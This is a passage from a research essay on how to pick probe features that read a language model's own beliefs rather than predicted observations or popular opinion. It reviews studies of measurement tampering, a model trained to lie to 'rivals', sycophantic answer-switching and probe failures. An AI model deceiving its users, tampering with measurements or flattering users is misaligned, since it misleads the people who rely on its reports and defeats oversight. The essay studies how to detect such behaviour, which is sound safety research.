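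Neither theorem applies directly to choosing among frozen candidates. The impossibility result is about training that depends only on an AI's behaviour, whereas a probe reads its activations. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback from methods that read activations to future work. Outcomes also don't change the model here, so it can't learn to please whoever records them.

The same reasoning still applies to choosing among the candidates, because scoring uses only their answers. A candidate that correctly predicts errors in the record still scores highest. Reading activations helps because it can add the model-belief feature to the candidates, and because it lets researchers run checks that don't depend on outcomes.

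One such check is to keep the question the same and change the instrument described in the background text, just as researchers could change the resolver to find an adjudicator feature. If they change the text so that a guard will open the vault instead of checking the camera, a predicted-observation feature should change its answer on the nights when the camera is wrong, but a model-belief feature should not.

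Another check adapts a proposal in *ELK prize results*. It uses a series of thefts in which the thief puts a screen with a false picture in front of the camera. The screen takes one second to go up in the first theft, half a second in the next, and so on, until it goes up between two frames and the camera doesn't record the movement. The diamond is missing every time, so the model-belief feature should hardly change. A feature that represents what a person would conclude from the footage should jump from "missing" to "present" at the first theft where the footage doesn't show the screen going up. The original proposal would penalise a reporter in training if its answers changed a lot when the AI's internal state changed only a little. The Alignment Research Center objected that a small change in that state can represent a big change in the world, as when someone adds "not" to a sentence,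 so the penalty could fall on the direct translator. This objection matters less when researchers write the series themselves and already know which situations are similar.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, so that it can later answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. But no training example can come from an ideal evaluator, so the model might just learn to imitate a somewhat better version of the evaluators it has seen.

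### Empirical adequacy and truth

Philosophers of science disagree about a similar gap between theories and observations. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen calls a theory empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true. A true theory must also be right about things nobody can observe, such as electrons. Van Fraassen thinks that science aims only at empirical adequacy, and that a scientist can accept a theory without believing what it says about unobservable things.

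Empirical adequacy requires being right about everything that people could observe, whether or not anyone does. Someone could observe whether a diamond is in a vault by opening it and looking. A feature that indicates the diamond is present when the vault is empty is not even empirically adequate, because it fits only the readings that somebody recorded. *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical footage, one with the diamond in the vault and one without it, which a visitor could tell apart. In contrast, two theories of dark matter might make the same predictions about everything that anyone could ever observe, so no outcome could show which was true. Most questions people want to ask a language model are more like the one about the diamond, in that someone could check the answer by observation.

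Realists, who think successful theories are at least approximately true, reply to van Fraassen that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. They put most weight on novel predictions. In the 1810s, Siméon Poisson worked out that Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago tested it and found the spot. Van Fraassen answers that scientists discard theories that fail, so only successful ones remain. Realists object that this selection explains why the remaining theories fit old observations but not why they correctly predict new ones.

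The realist argument is weaker for candidate truth features because it works when the only alternative to truth is luck. A predicted-observation feature also predicts new readings well, and not by luck. New readings therefore make both features more credible than one that succeeds by chance, but they don't favour the model-belief feature over the predicted-observation feature.

Realists have also had to refine their argument because Fresnel believed light was a vibration in an ether, which turned out not to exist. Many now claim truth only for the parts of a theory that produced the successful prediction. This version is more useful here. If a model correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, it probably represents both the theft and the false picture somewhere. The prediction is evidence that the model contains the truth, but not that the highest-scoring feature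 represents it.

### Experiments on measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests whether researchers can find the truth in a model trained to predict measurements. It uses four datasets in which the measurements are sometimes all wrong in the same direction. The simplest contains short computer programs that may remove an object called "Diamond" from a list called "vault". Three measurements report the shine, hardness and name of what the list contains. A program can remove the diamond but keep all three measurements the same by leaving an equally hard rock and rewriting the functions that report shine and name.

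Each collection had a trusted set of examples without tampering and a larger untrusted set. For each collection, they trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to separate real positives, where the measurements correctly show success, from fake positives, where tampering makes the measurements falsely show success. They used the true answers for the untrusted set only to evaluate the techniques and decide which ones to feature in the paper.

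| Examples | Measurements | Truth to recover | Best result without the true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that may remove a diamond | Shine, hardness and name | Is the diamond still in the list? | Ranked real above fake about 93% of the time (chance is 50%) |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | Did it make the money? | Better than simple baselines, but far from perfect |
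| Texts edited according to a list of conditions | Three properties of the edited text | Did the last condition hold? | Somewhat better than simple baselines |
| Computer functions with test cases | Whether each test passes | Is the function correct? | No better than simple baselines |

A probe trained to separate trusted examples from those with conflicting measurements worked best on the stories and edited texts, and scored 93% on the diamonds. When measurements conflict, such as when the hardness reading suggests a diamond and the name doesn't, something has probably gone wrong. The probe sometimes also recognised tampering that had fooled all three measurements. The paper is inconsistent about how good the diamond result is, saying in one place that no technique came close to a probe trained on the true answers and in another that several almost matched it.

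In one variation, the stories stated outright whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, and the probe no longer detected tampering reliably. Roger and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to predict whether the auditor would find evidence. In that case, the probe would have found another feature that represents a predicted observation.

These results are also limited because the models were small, with at most 7 billion weights. Replacing the programming keywords with arbitrary letters barely changed the diamond results, so the model probably relied on patterns in the text rather than an understanding of the code. The researchers or another model wrote the tampering into the examples, and nobody trained an AI to hide it.

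The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using a model's internals to check whether it predicts a diamond on camera for the normal reason. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same diamond. If a robber swaps in a perfect copy between two frames, the picture stays the same for a different reason, and the model's internal computation might differ too. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many detectors of unusual internal activity. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked for every model and task.

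*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents the most relevant method for choosing candidates. The method learns several concepts that fit the known examples but disagree about new ones, and it did well at detecting measurement tampering. A researcher still has to decide which concept to keep, and could use an independent measurement of the cases where the concepts disagree to do so.

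### When a second measurement separates them

A second measurement helps only if it usually avoids the error that the model predicted in the first. Suppose the camera makes predictable errors on 1% of nights, and researchers use a second instrument on the nights when the two features disagree. The table shows how often the second instrument agrees with the model-belief feature, depending on how often the instrument repeats the camera's error.

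| Second instrument repeats the error | Model-belief feature wins | Disagreements needed | Nights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 80% | 20 | 2,000 |
| 30% | 70% | 47 | 4,700 |
| 40% | 60% | 194 | 19,400 |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 60% | 40% | 194, but the test picks the wrong feature | 19,400 |

Holding back one of the usual measurements may not be enough to distinguish truth from good prediction. In the untrusted diamond examples, 10% of the programs fool all three measurements, and 2.5% fool the first two but not the third. If researchers fixed the candidates using the first two measurements and tested them on the third, the third would also be wrong for 80% of the programs that fooled the first two. On those programs, the predicted-observation feature would match the third measurement far more often than the truth feature would. Roger and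 colleagues chose these proportions, but anything that fools two similar instruments may well fool a third.

Instruments that work in different ways are less likely to share an error. A laboratory test on a blood sample doesn't depend on light passing through skin, so it avoids the oximeter's error. Similarly, a faulty sum function that returns twice its first input passes every test that adds a number to itself, such as 2 + 2, but fails on 1 + 2. The Alignment Research Center notes that consistent views from different cameras suggest there is a real diamond in front of them. The strength of this evidence depends on what the cameras have in common. If three cameras each independently show a false diamond on 1% of nights, all three will do so on one night in a million. If a shared fault makes all three show a false diamond on one night in 200, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

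Researchers should also record the candidate features' answers before choosing the second instrument, then pick that instrument at random from several suitable ones. Once the answers are recorded, a feature that predicts what the camera would show can't be adjusted to match a blood test or a jeweller's inspection. A feature that represents what all the instruments would show could still pass, but it would differ from the truth only where most of those instruments are wrong.

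Later observations can also provide independent measurements. A forged bank website may fool an auditor today, but the company will discover the money is missing when it tries to spend it. This later evidence is useful because it comes from a different consequence of the same fact, whereas another reading from the same camera a year later would have the same weakness as the first.

When no good second instrument exists, researchers can stage cases where they already know the answer. Christiano and colleagues considered having one person secretly tamper with the vault while another watches the footage, so that the first person knows what happened even if the second can't tell. This would catch a feature that tracks what the camera shows or what an ordinary observer would believe, but not one that represents everything a very careful person could work out, because people can only stage tricks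 that people understand. For tricks that only the model understands, researchers would need a measurement that shows the result even if nobody knows how the trick worked, such as taking the diamond out of the vault and testing it.

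## Does a feature chosen on questions that resolve stay accurate on questions that never do?

Some questions can never be resolved by any measurement, such as whether it rained on a certain hill on a certain day 3,000 years ago, or how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. People would especially like a model's opinion on these questions because they can't check the answers themselves. A candidate truth feature gives a probability for them too, but there will never be an outcome to score it against, so whether to trust it depends on how far the feature's accuracy on other questions carries over.

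### Is there a fact to track?

Past events without records are the easiest case. Whether it rained on a particular hill on a given day has a definite answer, but the evidence is missing. This group shrinks over time because new techniques, such as reading DNA from old bones, can supply the missing evidence.

A question about the very distant future, such as whether people will be alive in the year 10,000, will have an answer, but too late to help anyone choose a feature now. Even if a statement about that future is neither true nor false yet, a forecast about it can be good or bad.

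Hidden causes are less clear-cut. There is usually a fact about whether asbestos caused a man's cancer. But if he was also a heavy smoker and either exposure would have been enough, the question of what caused the cancer may have no single answer. In the extreme case, two theories about a hidden cause agree on every possible observation, and someone who shares van Fraassen's view of science can decline to believe either.

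Whether a counterfactual question has a definite answer depends on how fully other facts determine the result. A glass that nobody dropped would have broken if it had fallen on a stone floor. But if a patient's recovery without treatment would have depended partly on chance, perhaps the only fact is a probability. A feature that gives 70% might then be exactly right, but no outcome could show this.

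Moral claims are the most disputed. Moral realists think there is a fact about whether eating meat is wrong. Expressivists think the sentence "eating meat is wrong" mainly expresses an attitude, and relativists think it is true only relative to some society's standards. If the relativists are right, the human-belief feature may be the one to read on moral questions, even if it does worse than the other candidates on everything else.

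### What the inference assumes

To trust a chosen feature on questions like these, we need four premises:

1. The feature does best on questions that resolve.
2. The model still computes the same quantity when the question will never resolve.
3. That quantity still represents the model's best estimate of what is true.
4. The model's best estimate is worth having.

Later outcomes directly test only the first premise. A probe gives a number for any text, even text that makes no claim, such as a shopping list, so a score for a counterfactual doesn't show that the model computed anything relevant. The last premise can fail even if the others hold. A model's best estimate of Bronze Age rainfall may be no better than the local climate average, in which case even a probe that read the estimate perfectly would add nothing to that average.

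### Two features that no outcome can separate

Suppose feature A always gives the model's best estimate, while feature B gives that estimate on questions that will resolve and popular opinion on questions that won't.

| Question | Feature A | Feature B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the new bridge open by June? | 20% | 20% | No |
| Will the drug beat placebo? | 70% | 70% | Yes |
| Would war have broken out in 1914 if the archduke had survived? | 35% | 80% | None, ever |

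Suppose feature B gives the same answers as feature A on questions that resolve and the opposite answers on questions that never do. The two get identical scores however many questions resolve, so outcomes never change the odds between them. Consistency checks don't help either, because a statement and its negation either both resolve or both never do, and B's probabilities for the two can add up to 100% in either case. With ten unrelated questions that never resolve, reversing A's answers on each possible subset, including the empty one, gives 1,024 features with the same record.

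A linear probe could easily behave like B. Suppose the model represents its estimates about future events, its estimates about counterfactuals, and popular opinion about counterfactuals on three separate axes. A probe that adds the first two axes behaves like A, while one that adds the first and third behaves like B.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a small real example. A model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it correctly to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. The true bit and the answer the model should give always match with allies and always differ with rivals, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be reading either. Jayabahu scored each probe by how often it ranked a random case where the bit was 1 above a random case where it was 0. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every such pair backwards.

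In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to deceive rivals, probes trained on conversations with allies averaged 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds scored 1.000, so the information was still there. In another model, two probes were both perfect on new conversations with allies, but one scored 0.080 with rivals and the other 0.986. The setting is artificial because the prompt states the bit outright, but it shows that a probe's perfect record in one setting can be no guide to how it scores in another. Jayabahu fixed the problem by adding labelled examples from the second setting, but no such examples exist for questions that never resolve.

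### Does simplicity rule out the odd feature?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem with an invented colour, "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations alone don't justify expecting later ones to be green. Most people reject grue because it seems contrived, and feature B seems similarly contrived because it needs a rule for deciding which questions will resolve.

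This reply is convincing for lost records. Suppose two towns measured the rain on the same day in 1850, and one town's notebook later burned. The two questions contain no clue to which notebook burned, so the model can't treat them differently. A candidate feature that is accurate for the town whose notebook survived should be about as accurate for the other town.

The reply is weaker when the boundary follows something that the model represents anyway, such as the difference between moral and factual claims. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate questions nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics, from ordinary trivia. The probes scored about 0.995. Much of this came from wording, since a classifier that used only the words scored 0.94. But after the researchers removed what the words could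 predict, the probes still scored between 0.81 and 0.92. Models therefore seem to carry some signal that a question is unanswerable, and a feature like B could change its behavior based on that signal. The signal wouldn't exactly match the boundary between questions that resolve and questions that never do, because one of the study's two collections counts questions about the future as unanswerable, and many of those resolve.

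A shared mechanism would be a better reason to expect transfer than simplicity alone, because if a model checked every claim with one procedure, success on some claims would be evidence about the rest. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes such a procedure in a tiny model. Each training example paired two subjects with attributes, such as France's capital with Paris and Churchill's nationality with British. Either both attributes were correct or both were random. The model first memorised the correct pairs, then learned to compare the attribute in the text with the one it had memorised. A match made parts of its activations cancel out, leaving them smaller, and the step that rescales activations turned this difference in size into a truth direction. The model could then predict the second attribute more confidently when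 the first was correct.

Real text creates a similar incentive because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of labelled news articles, two events mentioned in the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as expected by chance.

This mechanism supports the premise that the model computes the same quantity everywhere, at least for claims it has memorised. But it counts against the premise that the quantity always represents truth, because "true" in this experiment means "most frequent in the training data". If a model using this mechanism were asked why an empire fell, it would compare each explanation with the most common one, which is what the human-belief feature represents. Large models may well have other mechanisms, and the researchers stress that the one they found is very simple.

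### How far truth probes carry

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B. They used about 1,200 statements each for definitions, facts about the world, logic and fiction, and 4,000 for ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. For example, one trained on definitions scored 0.99 on facts about the world.

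The labels for ethics record what people generally consider ethical, so this result is weaker evidence about moral claims than it appears. The result for fiction has a similar weakness, because "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only in the sense that it agrees with a well-known story. A probe that treats it like a fact about boiling water may be detecting agreement with an accepted account, in which case it would follow popular opinion even where that opinion is wrong.

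The same probes failed on two kinds of lie, scoring about 0.55 on both. In the first, the model dropped its original answer to a science question and agreed with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the user's expectation and counted as the lie. On this second kind, a probe for literal truth should have scored near 0 and a probe for what the user expects near 1, so these probes tracked neither reliably. The first failure is more worrying here because it occurs where a person's opinion and the model's own answer differ. It was less severe in the version of the model without chat training, where the probes scored 0.74, against 0.62 for the chat version in a matched comparison.

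A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together worked on all of them, so a general truth direction exists. After removing the shared directions, the researchers also found directions that separated true from false in one kind of statement but were near chance on the rest. They conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist. A search might therefore return a direction that works only on forecasts, and scoring it on more forecasts would never reveal the limitation. Finding the general direction required labels for every kind of statement, and labels aren't available for questions that never resolve.

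Probes can also transfer poorly from easier statements to harder ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* tested this with increasingly difficult statements about which countries cities are in. A probe trained on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" also worked on two facts joined by "and", but did much worse when the model had to count how many of five cities were in a country. A probe trained on counting two cities scored 0.57 on five, while one trained on five scored 0.82, so the information was present but in a different direction. In arithmetic, probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums.

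The layer and the prompt also mattered. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on simple statements got their negations almost exactly backwards between layers 4 and 10, but not in the middle layers. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement made the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the one found without the prompt. The study used only small models, with at most 9 billion weights, and read only the last token. Still, the probes did worst on problems that took several steps of reasoning, as questions about counterfactuals and hidden causes usually do.

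Unusual wording can weaken the signal that separates true statements from false ones. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on four sets of questions, altering true and false statements by adding typos, rearranging the words to sound like Yoda, or translating them into French and Spanish. With Llama 3.1 8B and the simplest set, every method scored 0.96 or above on the unaltered statements, and scores fell as the text became less like ordinary training text. Scores fell just as fast on questions that the model answered correctly. With one type of probe, they fell most for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights.

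Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version, so the decline shows that true and false statements became harder for any such probe to separate. A frozen candidate would be affected by this and by any change in the direction that separates them. Researchers can phrase unresolvable questions plainly and without typos, and should drop any candidate whose answers change a lot when they reword a question.

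Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging results in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in the older Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on simple statements also carried over to exam questions and trivia in Llama-3.1-8B. On the exam questions, they generally did better than probes trained on the exam itself. Keeping only the 80% of the model's trivia answers that a probe selected raised accuracy from 55% to 64%.

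If transfer improves with capability, the best models of 2026 may do much better than any model in these studies. But Bao and colleagues say their probes probably capture the overlap between fact and widely accepted belief. Every test they ran has answers that people already know, so a feature that tracks human belief could have passed nearly all of them. The studies all found good transfer between simple, familiar statements, but none tested it where people are wrong and the model is right.

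### When truth is not the most prominent feature

Benchmarks are easier than the questions people want to ask, which is another reason for caution. Canavan and colleagues used three complications to build harder tests for methods that use no labels and for methods that use labels only from an easy task, such as comparing two numbers.

In the tests with more prominent features, the model had to pick the correct solution to a school maths problem from two options. When the prompt said that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Another test used politicians' statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, every method except combinations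 of many probes sorted the statements by leaning. Questions about policy or morality that never resolve contain many political cues, so a probe might sort them by leaning too.

The second complication was unbalanced data, which matters for forecasts because most of them resolve "no". CCS got worse when every maths solution it trained on was correct, but did as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong. The researchers also tested how well methods detect malicious computer commands. When at least 99% of the training data was safe, the only method to score above 0.75 was a probe trained on number comparisons instead of the unbalanced data. It scored 0.87 in the larger of two models and 0.67 in the smaller.

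The last complication, questions without a definite answer, is the closest to the present problem. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method should give extreme scores to the maths and middling ones to the politics. They measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / Var(mixture)

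where Var is the variance of the scores and the mixture is half maths and half politics. If both sets of scores have the same average and the maths scores are three times as spread out, relative confidence is 4.5/(4.5 + 0.5), or 90%. If the two sets look identical, it is 50%. Every method without full labels scored below 60%, including some that ranked correct maths above incorrect maths more than 80% of the time. With equal averages, 60% means that the political scores are still 82% as spread out as the maths scores. The measure also falls when a method simply separates politics from maths, as CCS did, so a low value doesn't always mean overconfidence.

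One remedy the researchers tried closely resembles choosing a candidate by its record. They took 128 or 256 probes, scored each on the easy number comparisons and gave the better ones more weight. A probe that ranked 90% of the easy pairs correctly got about 20 times the weight of one that ranked 60% correctly. This helped only some of the time, and combining CCS with labels from the easy task was no more reliable. Number comparisons are very different from political questions, and a record on real forecasts might carry over better. But the researchers could detect these failures only because they had the right answers, so they couldn't detect similar failures on questions that never resolve.

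### Do good short-run forecasters agree about the long run?

People face the same problem when they decide whose forecasts to trust. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about events a few years away and about threats to humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two sets of answers, using the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved.

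The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of long-run risk were all close to zero, so picking out the best short-run forecasters would not have shown which view of long-run risk to prefer. The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so for AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change.

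This shows that people with equally good records can disagree widely about distant events, as features A and B do. It doesn't show that short-run skill is useless in the long run, because nobody yet knows whose long-run forecasts are right. The test was also weak, because thirty-eight questions are too few to measure a person's accuracy well. Even with perfect measurement and answers from all 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 would have looked like chance. Older long-range forecasts are little help because they rarely included degrees of confidence, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and will show whether accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over eight.

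### Testing at increasing distances

Researchers can do something similar with candidate features. They choose a candidate on questions that resolve soon, then score it, unchanged, on questions that are less and less like those. Each kind of unresolvable question is similar to some questions that do resolve.

| Kind of question | Closest questions that resolve | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
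| Past events without records | What a sealed or undiscovered record contains | Whether lost records resemble surviving ones |
| Counterfactuals | Average results of randomised trials | What would have happened to one person |
| Hidden causes | Causes that a later test reveals | Causes that leave no trace |
| Distant futures | Events one, five and twenty years away | Anything later |
| Moral claims | Factual claims that moral arguments rely on | The moral claim itself |

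Researchers should fix the order of the batches before any outcomes arrive, or they will be tempted to call a question distant only after the candidate gets it wrong. Besides time, distance can also involve subject, wording and the number of reasoning steps. A simple way to test distance in subject is to choose the candidate on questions about elections and sport, then score it on questions about laboratory results.

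Suppose the chosen candidate is right in 70% of its disagreements with the runner-up on questions that resolve after three months, 66% after one year and 60% after five years. Confirming that it is more accurate than the runner-up takes 47, 75 and 194 disagreements respectively. If its share falls to 55% at twenty years, confirmation takes 783. The questions that take longest to resolve are the best evidence of whether the candidate stays accurate on questions that never do, but their results arrive last and more of them are needed. Using models trained only on old text could shorten the wait, because the outcomes of later events are already known.

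A steady lead across all the batches would be good evidence that a feature does not gradually stop working, but it would not rule out feature B, which changes only at the point where questions stop resolving. To look for that kind of change, researchers can compare the leading candidates on unresolvable questions. Ying and colleagues measure the similarity between probes in a way that is equivalent to correlating their raw outputs on a given set of statements, which requires no labels. If two candidates with equally good records have a correlation of 0.95 on counterfactuals, it hardly matters which one researchers use there, although both could be wrong. If the correlation is 0.3, the choice does matter, and the outcomes so far don't show which candidate is better.

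Some questions that will never resolve still have a known correct probability. For example, nobody will ever find out whether Napoleon had an even number of hairs on his head when he died, and the correct probability is 50%. A candidate feature that gives 90% is overconfident on at least some questions without outcomes, and the results with political value judgements suggest that many current probes would make the same kind of mistake. Giving 50% is weaker evidence that a feature is accurate, since a feature that gave 50% to every unresolvable question would also get this one right.
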